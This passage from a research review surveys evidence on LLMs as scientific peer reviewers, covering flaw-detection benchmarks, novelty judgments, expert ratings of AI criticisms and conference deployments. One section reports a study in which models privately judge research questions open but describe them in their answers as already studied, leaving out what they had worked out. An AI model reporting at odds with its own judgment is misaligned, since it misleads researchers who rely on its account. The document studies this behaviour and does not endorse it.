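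This difference probably explains part of the gap between the 96% on clinical trials and the 77.9% on machine learning designs. The scoring explains some of it too, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for some models, while the *BMJ* errors weren't filtered this way. The two figures therefore can't show that LLM reviewers are better at medicine than at machine learning.

A valid flaw in *Tampered ML* does not necessarily overturn a paper's main conclusion. The pipeline selected experiments that much of the paper's argument depended on, but every source paper had at least two experiments. If a flaw ruins one of them, the others may still support the conclusion, and a reviewer would need the whole paper to decide.

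## Flaws in the research question, the measures and the claimed novelty

Framing flaws, such as measuring pupils' practice instead of their understanding, are the hardest kind to build a test around. Unlike biased randomisation, which breaks a rule that most experts accept, they often break no rule at all, and a reviewer has no wrong sentence to quote. Journals seldom retract papers for framing flaws, so benchmarks built from retractions contain very few. Experts also disagree about which papers have them, which makes it hard to write an answer key.

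There is therefore little direct evidence on framing flaws. Existing studies cover only parts of the problem, such as whether models detect an invalid measure, how often their criticisms concern a paper's contribution, and whether they can distinguish new work from old.

### A measure that misses what it names

Suppose a team claims that its training method improves a language model's reasoning, and measures reasoning with 1,000 arithmetic word problems. In 800 of them, a keyword suggests the right operation, as in "Sam had 9 apples and gave away 4. How many are left?" In the other 200, the keyword suggests the wrong operation, as in "Sam has 5 apples left after giving away 4. How many did he start with?" The word "left" suggests subtraction, but the answer is 5 + 4.

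| Problems | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 800 with a helpful keyword | 560 (70%) | 760 (95%) |
| 200 with a misleading keyword | 140 (70%) | 80 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 840 (84%) |

The paper reports only the bottom row. Its numbers are correct, its test set is large, and its abstract matches its tables, but the model has learned to follow keywords and has become worse at the problems that keywords can't solve. A reviewer can catch this only by asking what else could have raised the score and then looking at the problems.

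The test lacks *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. It includes content validity, which requires the tasks to cover every important aspect of the phenomenon. A valid test's scores should also correlate only with scores on tests of similar abilities, but this test's scores would correlate with scores on a keyword-spotting test.

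Experts could still disagree about whether the paper's flaw is fatal. Some might argue that the whole field uses these problems and that the authors need only replace "reasoning" with "word problems". Human reviewers disputed even some of the more concrete flaws in *Tampered ML*.

### Definitions, designs and measures

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Search, but Scan*, came closer than most to testing such flaws. Their benchmark, ScholScan, asks 1,800 questions about 715 papers and covers nine types of error. Three types bear on framing:

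- **Research question and definitions:** the paper leaves its central concept undefined or defines it inconsistently. One genetics paper counts DNA as part of a gene's "promoter region" if it lies within 1,000 base pairs of the gene's starting point. Elsewhere, the limit is 500 or 2,000.
- **Design and identifiability:** the design could not isolate the effect even with unlimited data. One paper credits a material's glow to a particular physical pathway, but says that its key experiment cannot distinguish that pathway from another.
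- **Measurement:** the measure differs from what it should capture. One paper compares a signal's brightness with the background, but takes the single darkest pixel as the background. If the signal is 1,000, the typical background 100 and the darkest pixel 20, the ratio comes out as 50 instead of 10.

Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors into accepted papers and extracted other errors from public reviews of rejected ICLR submissions. Ten experts then discarded 1,700 of the 3,500 candidate errors and revised most of the rest. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the 15 models tested, alongside their scores for arithmetic and wording.

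| Model | Input | Definitions | Design | Measures | Arithmetic and formulas | Wording | All nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 21.5 | 34.2 | 27.6 | 10.3 | 8.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 | Text | 16.1 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 22.5 |
| Grok 4 | Text | 9.3 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 A22B, thinking | Text | 8.9 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 5.1 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 11.4 |
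| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | Page images | 10.1 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Page images | 11.9 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 15.6 |

Most of these models did better on definitions, designs and measures than on arithmetic and wording. This seems to contradict the view that LLM reviewers catch small errors and miss deep ones, but part of the difference comes from the input. The software that converted pages to text garbled many formulas, and when GPT-5 was given images of the pages instead, it scored about as well on arithmetic as on measures. The wording errors were also hard to spot. In one paper, the abbreviation "LCSF" also appears as "LCS-F" and "LCFS".

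Some other flaw types were easier than the framing types. With text input, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.6 on data handling and 44.3 on sampling, well above its scores for definitions and measures.

These scores are not recall, and they may hide a much higher detection rate. A model that misses the listed error scores zero. A model that finds it earns points for its evidence and reasoning, and Li and colleagues then multiply the result by a penalty for reporting n other errors:

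0.9^min(n, 2) × exp(−0.6 × max(n − 2, 0)^1.5)

A model that finds and explains the listed error perfectly scores 81 if it also reports two others, and 15 if it reports four. The penalty applies even if the other errors are real.

In other ways, the task is easier than writing a review. The questions can name the type of error and the section to check, as in "Assess the Experiments section for Design & Identifiability issues." Many of the errors also make the paper contradict itself, as with the three conflicting definitions of a promoter region. A concept defined consistently but badly is a purer framing flaw, and it creates no contradiction to notice. Li and colleagues also left out reviewers' remarks about novelty because they considered such remarks subjective.

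Some of the difficulty was in finding the relevant passages. When Qwen3 received only the pages with the evidence, its score rose from 8.9 to 20.6 on definitions and from 16.2 to 27.9 on designs, but did not improve on wording. All these models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

### What LLM reviews criticise

Another approach is to count what LLM reviews discuss, since a review that never questions a paper's contribution will not report that the contribution is old or unimportant. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) took about 680 rejected ICLR papers and extracted the strengths and weaknesses that had mattered most to the decisions. They labelled each by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by its aspect (validity, novelty,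 clarity or impact). They labelled reviews written by eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models in the same way.

F1 measures agreement by combining precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. For novelty as a strength, DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Llama 3.1 405B all scored 0.66. For novelty as a weakness, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini scored 0.12 and Llama scored 0.01. The models often praised papers as new but rarely criticised them as unoriginal. Similarly, in the Stanford-led study of 2023, humans commented on novelty far more often than GPT-4 did.

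All three models scored 0.95 for validity as a weakness, but a model could reach that score by raising a validity problem in every review if human reviewers raised one in about 90% of the papers. The labels also record only the topic, so a request for another baseline could count as a match for an objection that the experiment proves nothing.

*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) provides the closest evidence on framing. The study compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with reviews by Gemma3-27B, a small open model, and used Gemma to sort every criticism by type. One type covers a paper's concepts, assumptions and contribution, and another covers its limitations and place in the field. Together, these two types made up 45.1% of human criticisms and 37.9% of Gemma's.

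The gap is fairly small, and it reverses if we compare the number of criticisms instead of their share. Gemma's reviews averaged about 13.5 criticisms and the human reviews about 6.9, so a Gemma review contained roughly five criticisms of these types and a human review three. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct. The sorting is also uncertain, because Gemma's labels matched human labels on only 78% of a sample.

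They also tried a prompt that stressed the importance of the research question, alternative explanations, and whether the evidence fits the claims. The prompt made the reviews sound more expert without changing their subjects much. On 600 papers, it raised Gemma's share from 37.7% to 40.6%, against 44.6% for humans. Gemma's score for how fully it argued its criticisms rose much more, from 1.77 to 2.96 on a five-point scale, while humans scored 1.58.

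Stronger models also emphasise different weaknesses from human reviewers. For *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, then grouped the weaknesses into 14 recurring themes. Complaints about weak or missing comparisons with baselines were especially common in the LLM reviews. Human reviewers more often objected that a paper had not analysed its computing costs.

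Neither complaint is usually about framing, but a missing baseline can be. If a simple existing method does just as well, the paper's claimed contribution disappears. The themes do not separate such cases from routine requests. Two themes do concern limited novelty, and another concerns the validity of benchmarks and metrics. However, the models had no web access, which made it harder for them to find earlier work.

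The models may also have some difficulty judging importance. All three rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none rated papers chosen for talks significantly higher than those accepted as posters. Human reviewers did, with median ratings of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. However, importance is only one of several reasons conferences choose papers for talks.

### Unstable judgments of novelty

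A score for a whole review can't show whether a model can judge novelty. *NovBench* (2026) points out that a model may just be writing fluent text that sounds like a review. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) therefore asked six models only about novelty. They took highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired each with a poorly rated paper whose originality most reviewers had disputed, or with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from the name of a research area. The models read abstracts with the results removed and chose the more novel idea in each pair.

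The answers depended heavily on the prompt, even though these pairs should have been easy. One version of the prompt told the model that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Without that statement, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of them. On pairs of human papers, removing the statement changed the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by about 7 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.

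Related papers helped only some of the models and sometimes misled them. In one case, a model had agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was new. When given separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients", although the papers didn't show that anyone had combined them.

### Open questions that sound studied

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that models can correctly judge that a question is open and still fail to say so. The study covers answers to researchers' questions about prior work, not full reviews, so its figures are not error rates for LLM reviewers. But a reviewer has to make a similar judgment when deciding what a paper adds.

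Zyskind drew 40 questions from papers accepted at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, all published after the models' training. The models could search for earlier papers but could not find the one that answered the question. Each model first gave an ordinary answer to a researcher planning a project. Then, in a fresh session with the same retrieved papers, it answered yes or no when asked whether anyone had studied the question, and gave a probability.

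Two other models labelled each ordinary answer as "studied", "hedged" or "open". An answer was hedged if it called the question partly studied, left its status unclear, or called it open while suggesting that earlier work had done most of it. The reporting gap is the share of questions that a model judged unstudied minus the share it plainly described as open.

| System | Judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Gap in points |
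|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." Its separate answer was no, with a 30% probability that the question had already been studied. The paper it cited tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

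Some hedging is reasonable, since a researcher needs to know about close earlier work, but the models often exaggerated how close it was. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly or fully answered one of the 40 questions, and GPT-6 Astra, checking independently, judged 34 of those claims wrong. The models themselves rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the cited papers separately, so their ordinary output, like ProReviewer's log, left out information they could work out.

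The closest paper caused much of the hedging. In another set of open questions, Zyskind replaced that paper with one that shared only the topic, and the proportion of hedged answers across the six systems fell from 61% to 33%. When a question had already been answered and the answering paper was available, the models plainly identified the question as answered in 88% to 100% of cases.

Zyskind then gave 22 models identical papers and compared their gaps with their scores on a public index of capability. Stronger models tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.81). This is partly due to how the gap is calculated, because a weak model that wrongly judges open questions to be already studied has a smaller gap. But the calculation does not explain the whole trend, because stronger models also described fewer of the 40 conference questions as open (a correlation of −0.75). Among the 16 current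 models, the correlation between capability and the gap was weaker, at 0.59.

LLM reviews with the same problem would raise false objections to novelty, but the older models tested by Shin and colleagues rarely objected to a paper's novelty. Tests on old papers can exaggerate how often models wrongly call new work old. In a set of ideas from ICLR 2022 and 2023, current models labelled 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel as already studied, compared with 28% of those rated least novel. The models had probably memorised the published papers. When Zyskind tested their memory without search, they appeared to recognise 72% of the most novel ideas and 33% of the least novel.

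The fix has the model first decide whether the question is open and, separately, check each cited paper. These judgments then fill a fixed template with the verdict, what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and a list of the other papers as related work. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly called the question open from 8% to 95%. Across all six systems, given identical papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models only to begin with their verdict raised it to 63%, because they then described earlier work as if it had answered much of the question.

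The template makes an answer consistent with the model's judgment, but it can't correct that judgment. With identical papers, Claude Fable 5.1 judged only 82% of the open questions to be unstudied, and its rebuilt answers called the same 82% open. The effect on readers is uncertain. Zyskind had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna read the answers and advise on whether to pursue each project. They recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work after 49% of answers, barely down from 52%.

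## Experts rate each criticism

When experts rate each criticism, a review can get credit for a sound objection that is on no list of known flaws. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists rated criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI. On the main measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher on average than the best human reviewer of each paper, but under this method a review loses no points for missing a fatal flaw.

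### Three models and the journals' own reviewers

The study covers 82 papers from the physical, biological and health sciences, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. Each paper had public reviews and a public pre-review draft, so the models read the same version as the human reviewers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers. The models could open supplementary files, run the papers' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites.

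Scientists from each paper's field then rated every criticism. A criticism counted as *fully positive* if they judged it correct, gave it the highest of three levels of significance, and found its evidence sufficient. They also chose the best and worst of each paper's human reviewers. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
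|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the other two models' smaller leads are not.

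These results are evidence against the view that AI reviewers make only surface comments. The scientists gave the highest significance rating to 68% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms and 53% of those from the top-rated human reviewers. However, they agreed less about significance than about any other question. Two scientists rating the same criticism chose the same significance level only 59.9% of the time.

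The evidence scores are a weaker measure of the reviewers' ability, because the prompt required the models to support each criticism with quotations and comments, while the journals' reviewers had no such instruction. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, and this could have biased them in either direction.

### Five criticisms against nine

The prompt told the models to report at most five criticisms, starting with the most significant, and to leave out minor ones. They averaged 4.2 per paper, while the human reviewers, who had no limit, averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter test for AI, but it probably raised the models' scores, because the main measure is a percentage of the criticisms made. If a human reviewer lists four important problems and then five small ones, 44% of the criticisms are important. If the reviewer had stopped after the first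 four, the figure would be 100%.

The totals differ considerably from the shares. The top-rated humans made 544 fully positive criticisms, about twice as many as GPT-5.2, which made 259. This may explain why the scientists were less impressed by GPT-5.2 when they compared whole reviews. They judged that it matched or beat the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, compared with 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30.3% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The totals are unfair to the models, though, because the limit stopped them from reporting more criticisms.

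The choice of papers matters even more for fundamental flaws. All 82 papers were eventually published, so few of the drafts can have had flaws that revision couldn't fix. Some may have had serious flaws that the authors fixed after review, but the study does not identify them. It also includes no rejected papers, so it can't show whether the models would recognise a paper that should not be published.

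The models may also have criticized papers too readily. The prompt allowed an empty review if a paper had no significant problems, but every AI review listed at least two.

### What the scientists objected to

The scientists wrote 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 types. Three types account for just over half of them:

- The model ignored what is normal in the field (54 comments).
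- It made harsh or unrealistic demands (46 comments).
- It said that something was missing when the paper included it (37 comments).

Kim and colleagues say that these three types also account for most of the incorrect criticisms. But in many of their examples of the first two types, the scientist accepted the facts and objected to how much weight the model gave them.

GPT-5.2 inflated a minor issue when it reviewed a particle physics paper from CERN, the European physics laboratory. The researchers had used simulations to set some of the numbers in their analysis. GPT-5.2 objected that they had not published those numbers, so outsiders could not reproduce the main result. This was true, but research teams at CERN normally keep such details internal, and the scientist who rated the comment called it irrelevant.

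In another case, the field's norms don't settle whether the criticism is right. A paper on farming and biodiversity used statistical models to project species losses of up to 89%. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the factors in those models explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. The scientist replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and called 36% impressive.

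A weak fit can still give a good estimate of the average effect, because individual sites can vary widely around that average. But a fit that is impressive for ecology can still be too weak to support a global projection, so the reply does not fully answer the objection. A specialist may excuse a flaw because it is common throughout the field.

The third type of mistake can produce a false report of a fatal flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper projecting air pollution in China had ignored the known tendency of climate models to underestimate fine particles there. That omission could have undermined the projections, but the paper had an equation that corrected for the underestimate. Kim and colleagues blame the way the review program handles long documents. When the material exceeds the model's limit, the program replaces earlier parts with a summary, which can lose details.

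The scientists also wrote 132 comments about the models' strengths, most often praising their attention to statistics (45 comments) and their reading of the authors' code (28). In a quantum physics paper, for example, GPT-5.2 compared the main formula with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions the authors had used. No other reviewer had made this comparison, and the scientist admitted to rarely making it because it takes too long.

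### What the models added and what they missed

About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews of the same paper. The scientists judged 81.8% of these extra points correct and 48.1% fully positive, compared with 84.4% and 54.8% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made. The extra points were therefore slightly less important on average.

The models also missed many of the humans' criticisms. Together, the three models made only 59.2% of the fully positive ones. They commented on the same part of the paper for 83.0% of all the human criticisms, but made the same criticism for only 46.3%. For instance, two reviewers may both criticise Figure 2, one because it has no error bars and the other because its colours are hard to tell apart.

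Kim and colleagues used these ratings to build PeerReview Bench, which tests newer models on 78 of the papers. Recall is the share of the humans' fully positive criticisms that a model also makes. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that are fully positive. Another AI judges this by answering the scientists' three questions. The table shows some results, with a limit of five criticisms unless stated otherwise.

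| Model | Precision | Recall | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4, limit of 15 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 4.6 |

The newer models did not clearly improve on the older ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower recall than their predecessors, partly because they made fewer criticisms. When GPT-5.4 was allowed up to 15 criticisms instead of five, it made about twice as many and its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. Its precision did not fall, which suggests that the limit of five had not inflated it much.

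The precision figures are doubtful, however, because the AI judge was much more lenient than the scientists. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the judge accepted 88.9%. The figures were 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The two tests did not use exactly the same papers, but this can hardly explain why the gap was 29 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Gemini. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among the judge's faults.

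### Claude Opus 4.8 against well-paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) reported a clearer win for AI. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service developed by Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science that pays outside experts well to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

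King and Worthington compared 134 of these reviews, covering 124 drafts, with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. In one version, the model received only the anonymised draft and the human reviewers' instructions. In the other, it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5 judged which review of each draft was better, both overall and on the topics relevant to that draft. Former editors of major journals judged a sample. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors knew which reviews were written by AI. The AI reviews won on every criterion, by what King and Worthington call wide margins. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the rate in the human reviews.

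An AI judge may prefer text that sounds like AI. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and still concluded that the AI reviews were better. The editors' verdict, which doesn't rely on an AI judge, also supports that conclusion.

The error rates reverse the result of Kim and colleagues, whose three models were wrong more often than the top-rated humans. One reason may be that Opus 4.8 is newer than those models and ran at its highest reasoning setting. The two studies may also have counted different things as errors. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscript. That check can catch false statements about what the paper says, but not requests that make no sense in its field, which were the most common complaint in the earlier study.

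The instructions to the human reviewers limit what the result can show about fatal flaws. rapidPeer tells reviewers to be comprehensive and help the author revise, and not to focus on whether the paper meets a journal's standard. King and Worthington contrast this with journal reviewers who search for "a fatal flaw on p.3 so they can stop reading". A rapidPeer reviewer who thinks a study can't answer its question might therefore mention this briefly and write two pages on what the author can still improve. Opus 4.8 followed the same instructions in one version of the test, so that comparison was fair, but it tested which reviewer gives better help with a revision rather than which is better at judging whether a paper's conclusion fails. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice improved the papers.

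### Mixed results at medical journals

Two studies of medical papers reached different conclusions. One, by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, appeared in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal* in 2026 and covered 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. *Just Ask the Model*, a study of AI research evaluation, cites this work as evidence that AI reviewers pay less attention to interpretation and originality, where many framing flaws would come up. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but "lacks insight, critical judgment, and contextual awareness".

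In *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), two editors of a cardiology journal scored reviews of 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote 41 of the reviews, and humans wrote 77. The investigators put all the reviews into one format before scoring to hide their origin. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human reviews averaged 11.4.

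The AI reviews were rated much higher than the human reviews but were no better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. They recommended rejecting 60% of the papers that the journal had rejected and 25% of those it had accepted. The figures for the human reviewers' majority view were 56% and 12%. The samples are small, and rejection is a poor sign of a fatal flaw here, because all 40 manuscripts have since been published. The editors' seven criteria for rating reviews included balance, politeness and a clear recommendation, but none covered whether a review had found the paper's most serious problem.

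### How similar AI reviews are

Several AI reviews of the same paper may add little to one another, even if each is good. Kim and colleagues measured this by pairing a criticism from one review with a criticism from another review of the same paper. The two criticisms matched in 20.9% of pairs when the reviews came from different models, compared with 3.4% when they came from two humans. The overlap between models was even higher than the overlap within a single AI review, where 13.5% of pairs matched.

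The true gap is probably smaller than sixfold, because this measure falls as reviews get longer. Suppose two reviewers share half of their points. If each makes four, there are 2 matches among 16 pairs, or 12.5%. If each makes eight, there are 4 matches among 64 pairs, or 6.25%. The human reviews were about twice as long as the AI ones, which alone could double the gap. The models also received identical instructions to put the most significant problems first, which would push them towards the same few points.

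The human figure also depends heavily on a correction for mistakes by the AI judge that matched the criticisms. In a trial, this judge found 87.1% of the true matches, but also wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs of different criticisms, or 3.2%. The corrected rate is therefore

(observed rate − 0.032) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1)

where 0.968 is the share of different pairs that the judge correctly kept apart. The correction lowers the human rate from 6.0% to 3.4% and hardly changes the rate for AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 0% to 7.7% for humans and 16.2% to 25.4% for AI, so the models clearly overlapped more, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

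Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviews of different papers also resemble each other more than human reviews do. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR 2026 papers, then scored how similar reviews of different papers were in wording and meaning. The scores were 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for humans. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

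The difference was much smaller among the reviews that ICLR 2026 actually received. The figure was 0.486 for reviews that a detector classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest. A smaller gap is not surprising, because conference reviewers use different models and prompts, and some of the remaining reviews may have been partly written by AI.

Two reviews can use similar wording without raising the same problems, so Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, had a model list the problems in each review and match them. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The number of new problems that a third review adds to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

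AI use probably explains part of this rise. In those two years, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI text overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having a model rewrite human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point, so most of the gap does not come from style. But the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The detector doesn't show whether a reviewer used AI to find problems or only to polish the text, and Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the change.

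A panel of reviewers who all notice the same things is no better than one of them at catching a fatal flaw. AI reviewers differ enough that pooling different models increased the number of planted errors found. A review system can also be designed for variety. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.31 for its own system, up to 0.25 for other systems built from AI agents, and 0.43 for human committees.

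If a paper has a fatal flaw, though, every good reviewer should mention it, so agreement is not always a fault. One of the examples of redundancy in the study by Kim and colleagues comes from reviews of the paper on NequIP, a program that predicts the forces between atoms. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both challenged the paper's claim that NequIP needs up to 1,000 times less training data than existing methods.

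GPT-5.2 pointed out that the training and test data might contain nearly identical moments from the same simulation. Claude objected that the paper compares NequIP trained on 133 structures with a rival trained on 133,500, without testing the rival on fewer. If the rival had done just as well with 1,000 structures, it would need less than eight times as much data as NequIP. Both criticisms cast doubt on the paper's headline claim, which an editor might find useful to know.

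### Good comments and serious flaws

The scientists' top rating covers useful requests as well as fatal flaws, so a higher score doesn't show that an AI reviewer finds more fatal flaws than a human does. Researchers have to count fatal flaws separately to learn that.

Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues collected every flaw that any human or AI reviewer had raised in 600 machine learning papers, had a model check each one against the paper, and labelled it critical or minor. Some of the AI systems found a larger share of the critical flaws than the human reviewers did. This is more direct evidence that AI reviewers find serious problems than a high average rating for their comments would be. However, "critical" covers methodological errors in general, not only those that overturn the main conclusion, and the list omits any flaw that all the reviewers missed. The main judge was also a small model,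 Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Only the human reviewers' scores differed between accepted and rejected papers in that study. Baumann and colleagues found a smaller gap in how well human and AI scores separated accepted from rejected papers, using 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with both human and AI reviews. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score would rank the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71%. Part of this gap may arise because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores gives a more reliable result.

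AI reviewers also give higher scores to papers that have been rewritten, even though rewriting can make a paper clearer but can't fix a badly designed experiment. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers in response to an AI review, without any new research, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

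## AI reviews at computer science conferences

New submissions are a better place to look for fundamental flaws than published journal papers, because peer review has usually removed some of the worst flaws before publication. Several computer science conferences have now run AI reviewers on thousands of submissions. But nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a new submission, so the organisers mostly asked people whether the reviews had helped.

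### Reviews for authors before submission

In November 2025, Google offered its review system, PAT, to authors submitting to the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference. It did the same for ICML in January 2026. Each paper got one review, which only its authors saw. PAT reviewed over 4,700 papers, about 4,500 of them for ICML. The STOC version checked only the mathematics, while the ICML version also looked for problems in experiments, such as confounding factors and missing comparisons. Both ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one PAT used on SPOT.

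Jayaram and colleagues surveyed the authors afterwards.

| Answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a substantive theory gap | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | no figure | 31% |

The ICML figures differ between accounts. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report 869 responses, of which only 73.3% rated the feedback very or mostly helpful. They also explain that the 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% only authors whose papers contained experiments, so the shares among all respondents are presumably lower.

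In one of the two kinds of serious bug that authors described in their comments, the method itself fails. The author who had to change and add seven or eight pages had misapplied a mathematical tool. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes this author as saying that the bug "made our proof entirely incorrect". Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, reported "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm" and fixed it before the deadline.

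In the other kind, the result is true but its proof is wrong. PAT found a contradiction in one author's proof of a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one. The author called the lemma "a simple fact" and wrote a new proof. If the main theorem relied on this lemma, the original paper did not support its conclusion, even though the conclusion was true.

These cases are good evidence that PAT can find fundamental flaws in unpublished work, because the authors checked the reports themselves and had a reason to dispute them. The cases don't show how often PAT finds such flaws.

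### What an hour of repairs measures

The survey counted a theory gap as substantive if it took the author more than an hour to fix. Repair time is a poor measure of how much damage an error did. Jason Li, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said PAT had found an error that was "easily fixable" but took two hours to write down. The survey would count that error as substantive. But an author may need only a minute to change the interval in a theorem that is false on an open interval and true on a closed one, and the survey would not count that error.

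The survey question is also a poor measure of the worst errors. An author who discovers that the main theorem is beyond repair may abandon the paper and ignore the survey, or may answer no because no fix was possible.

Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML's figure is higher than STOC's because machine learning papers are less rigorous. The two conferences also used different versions of PAT, and their authors may have differed on what counts as a gap.

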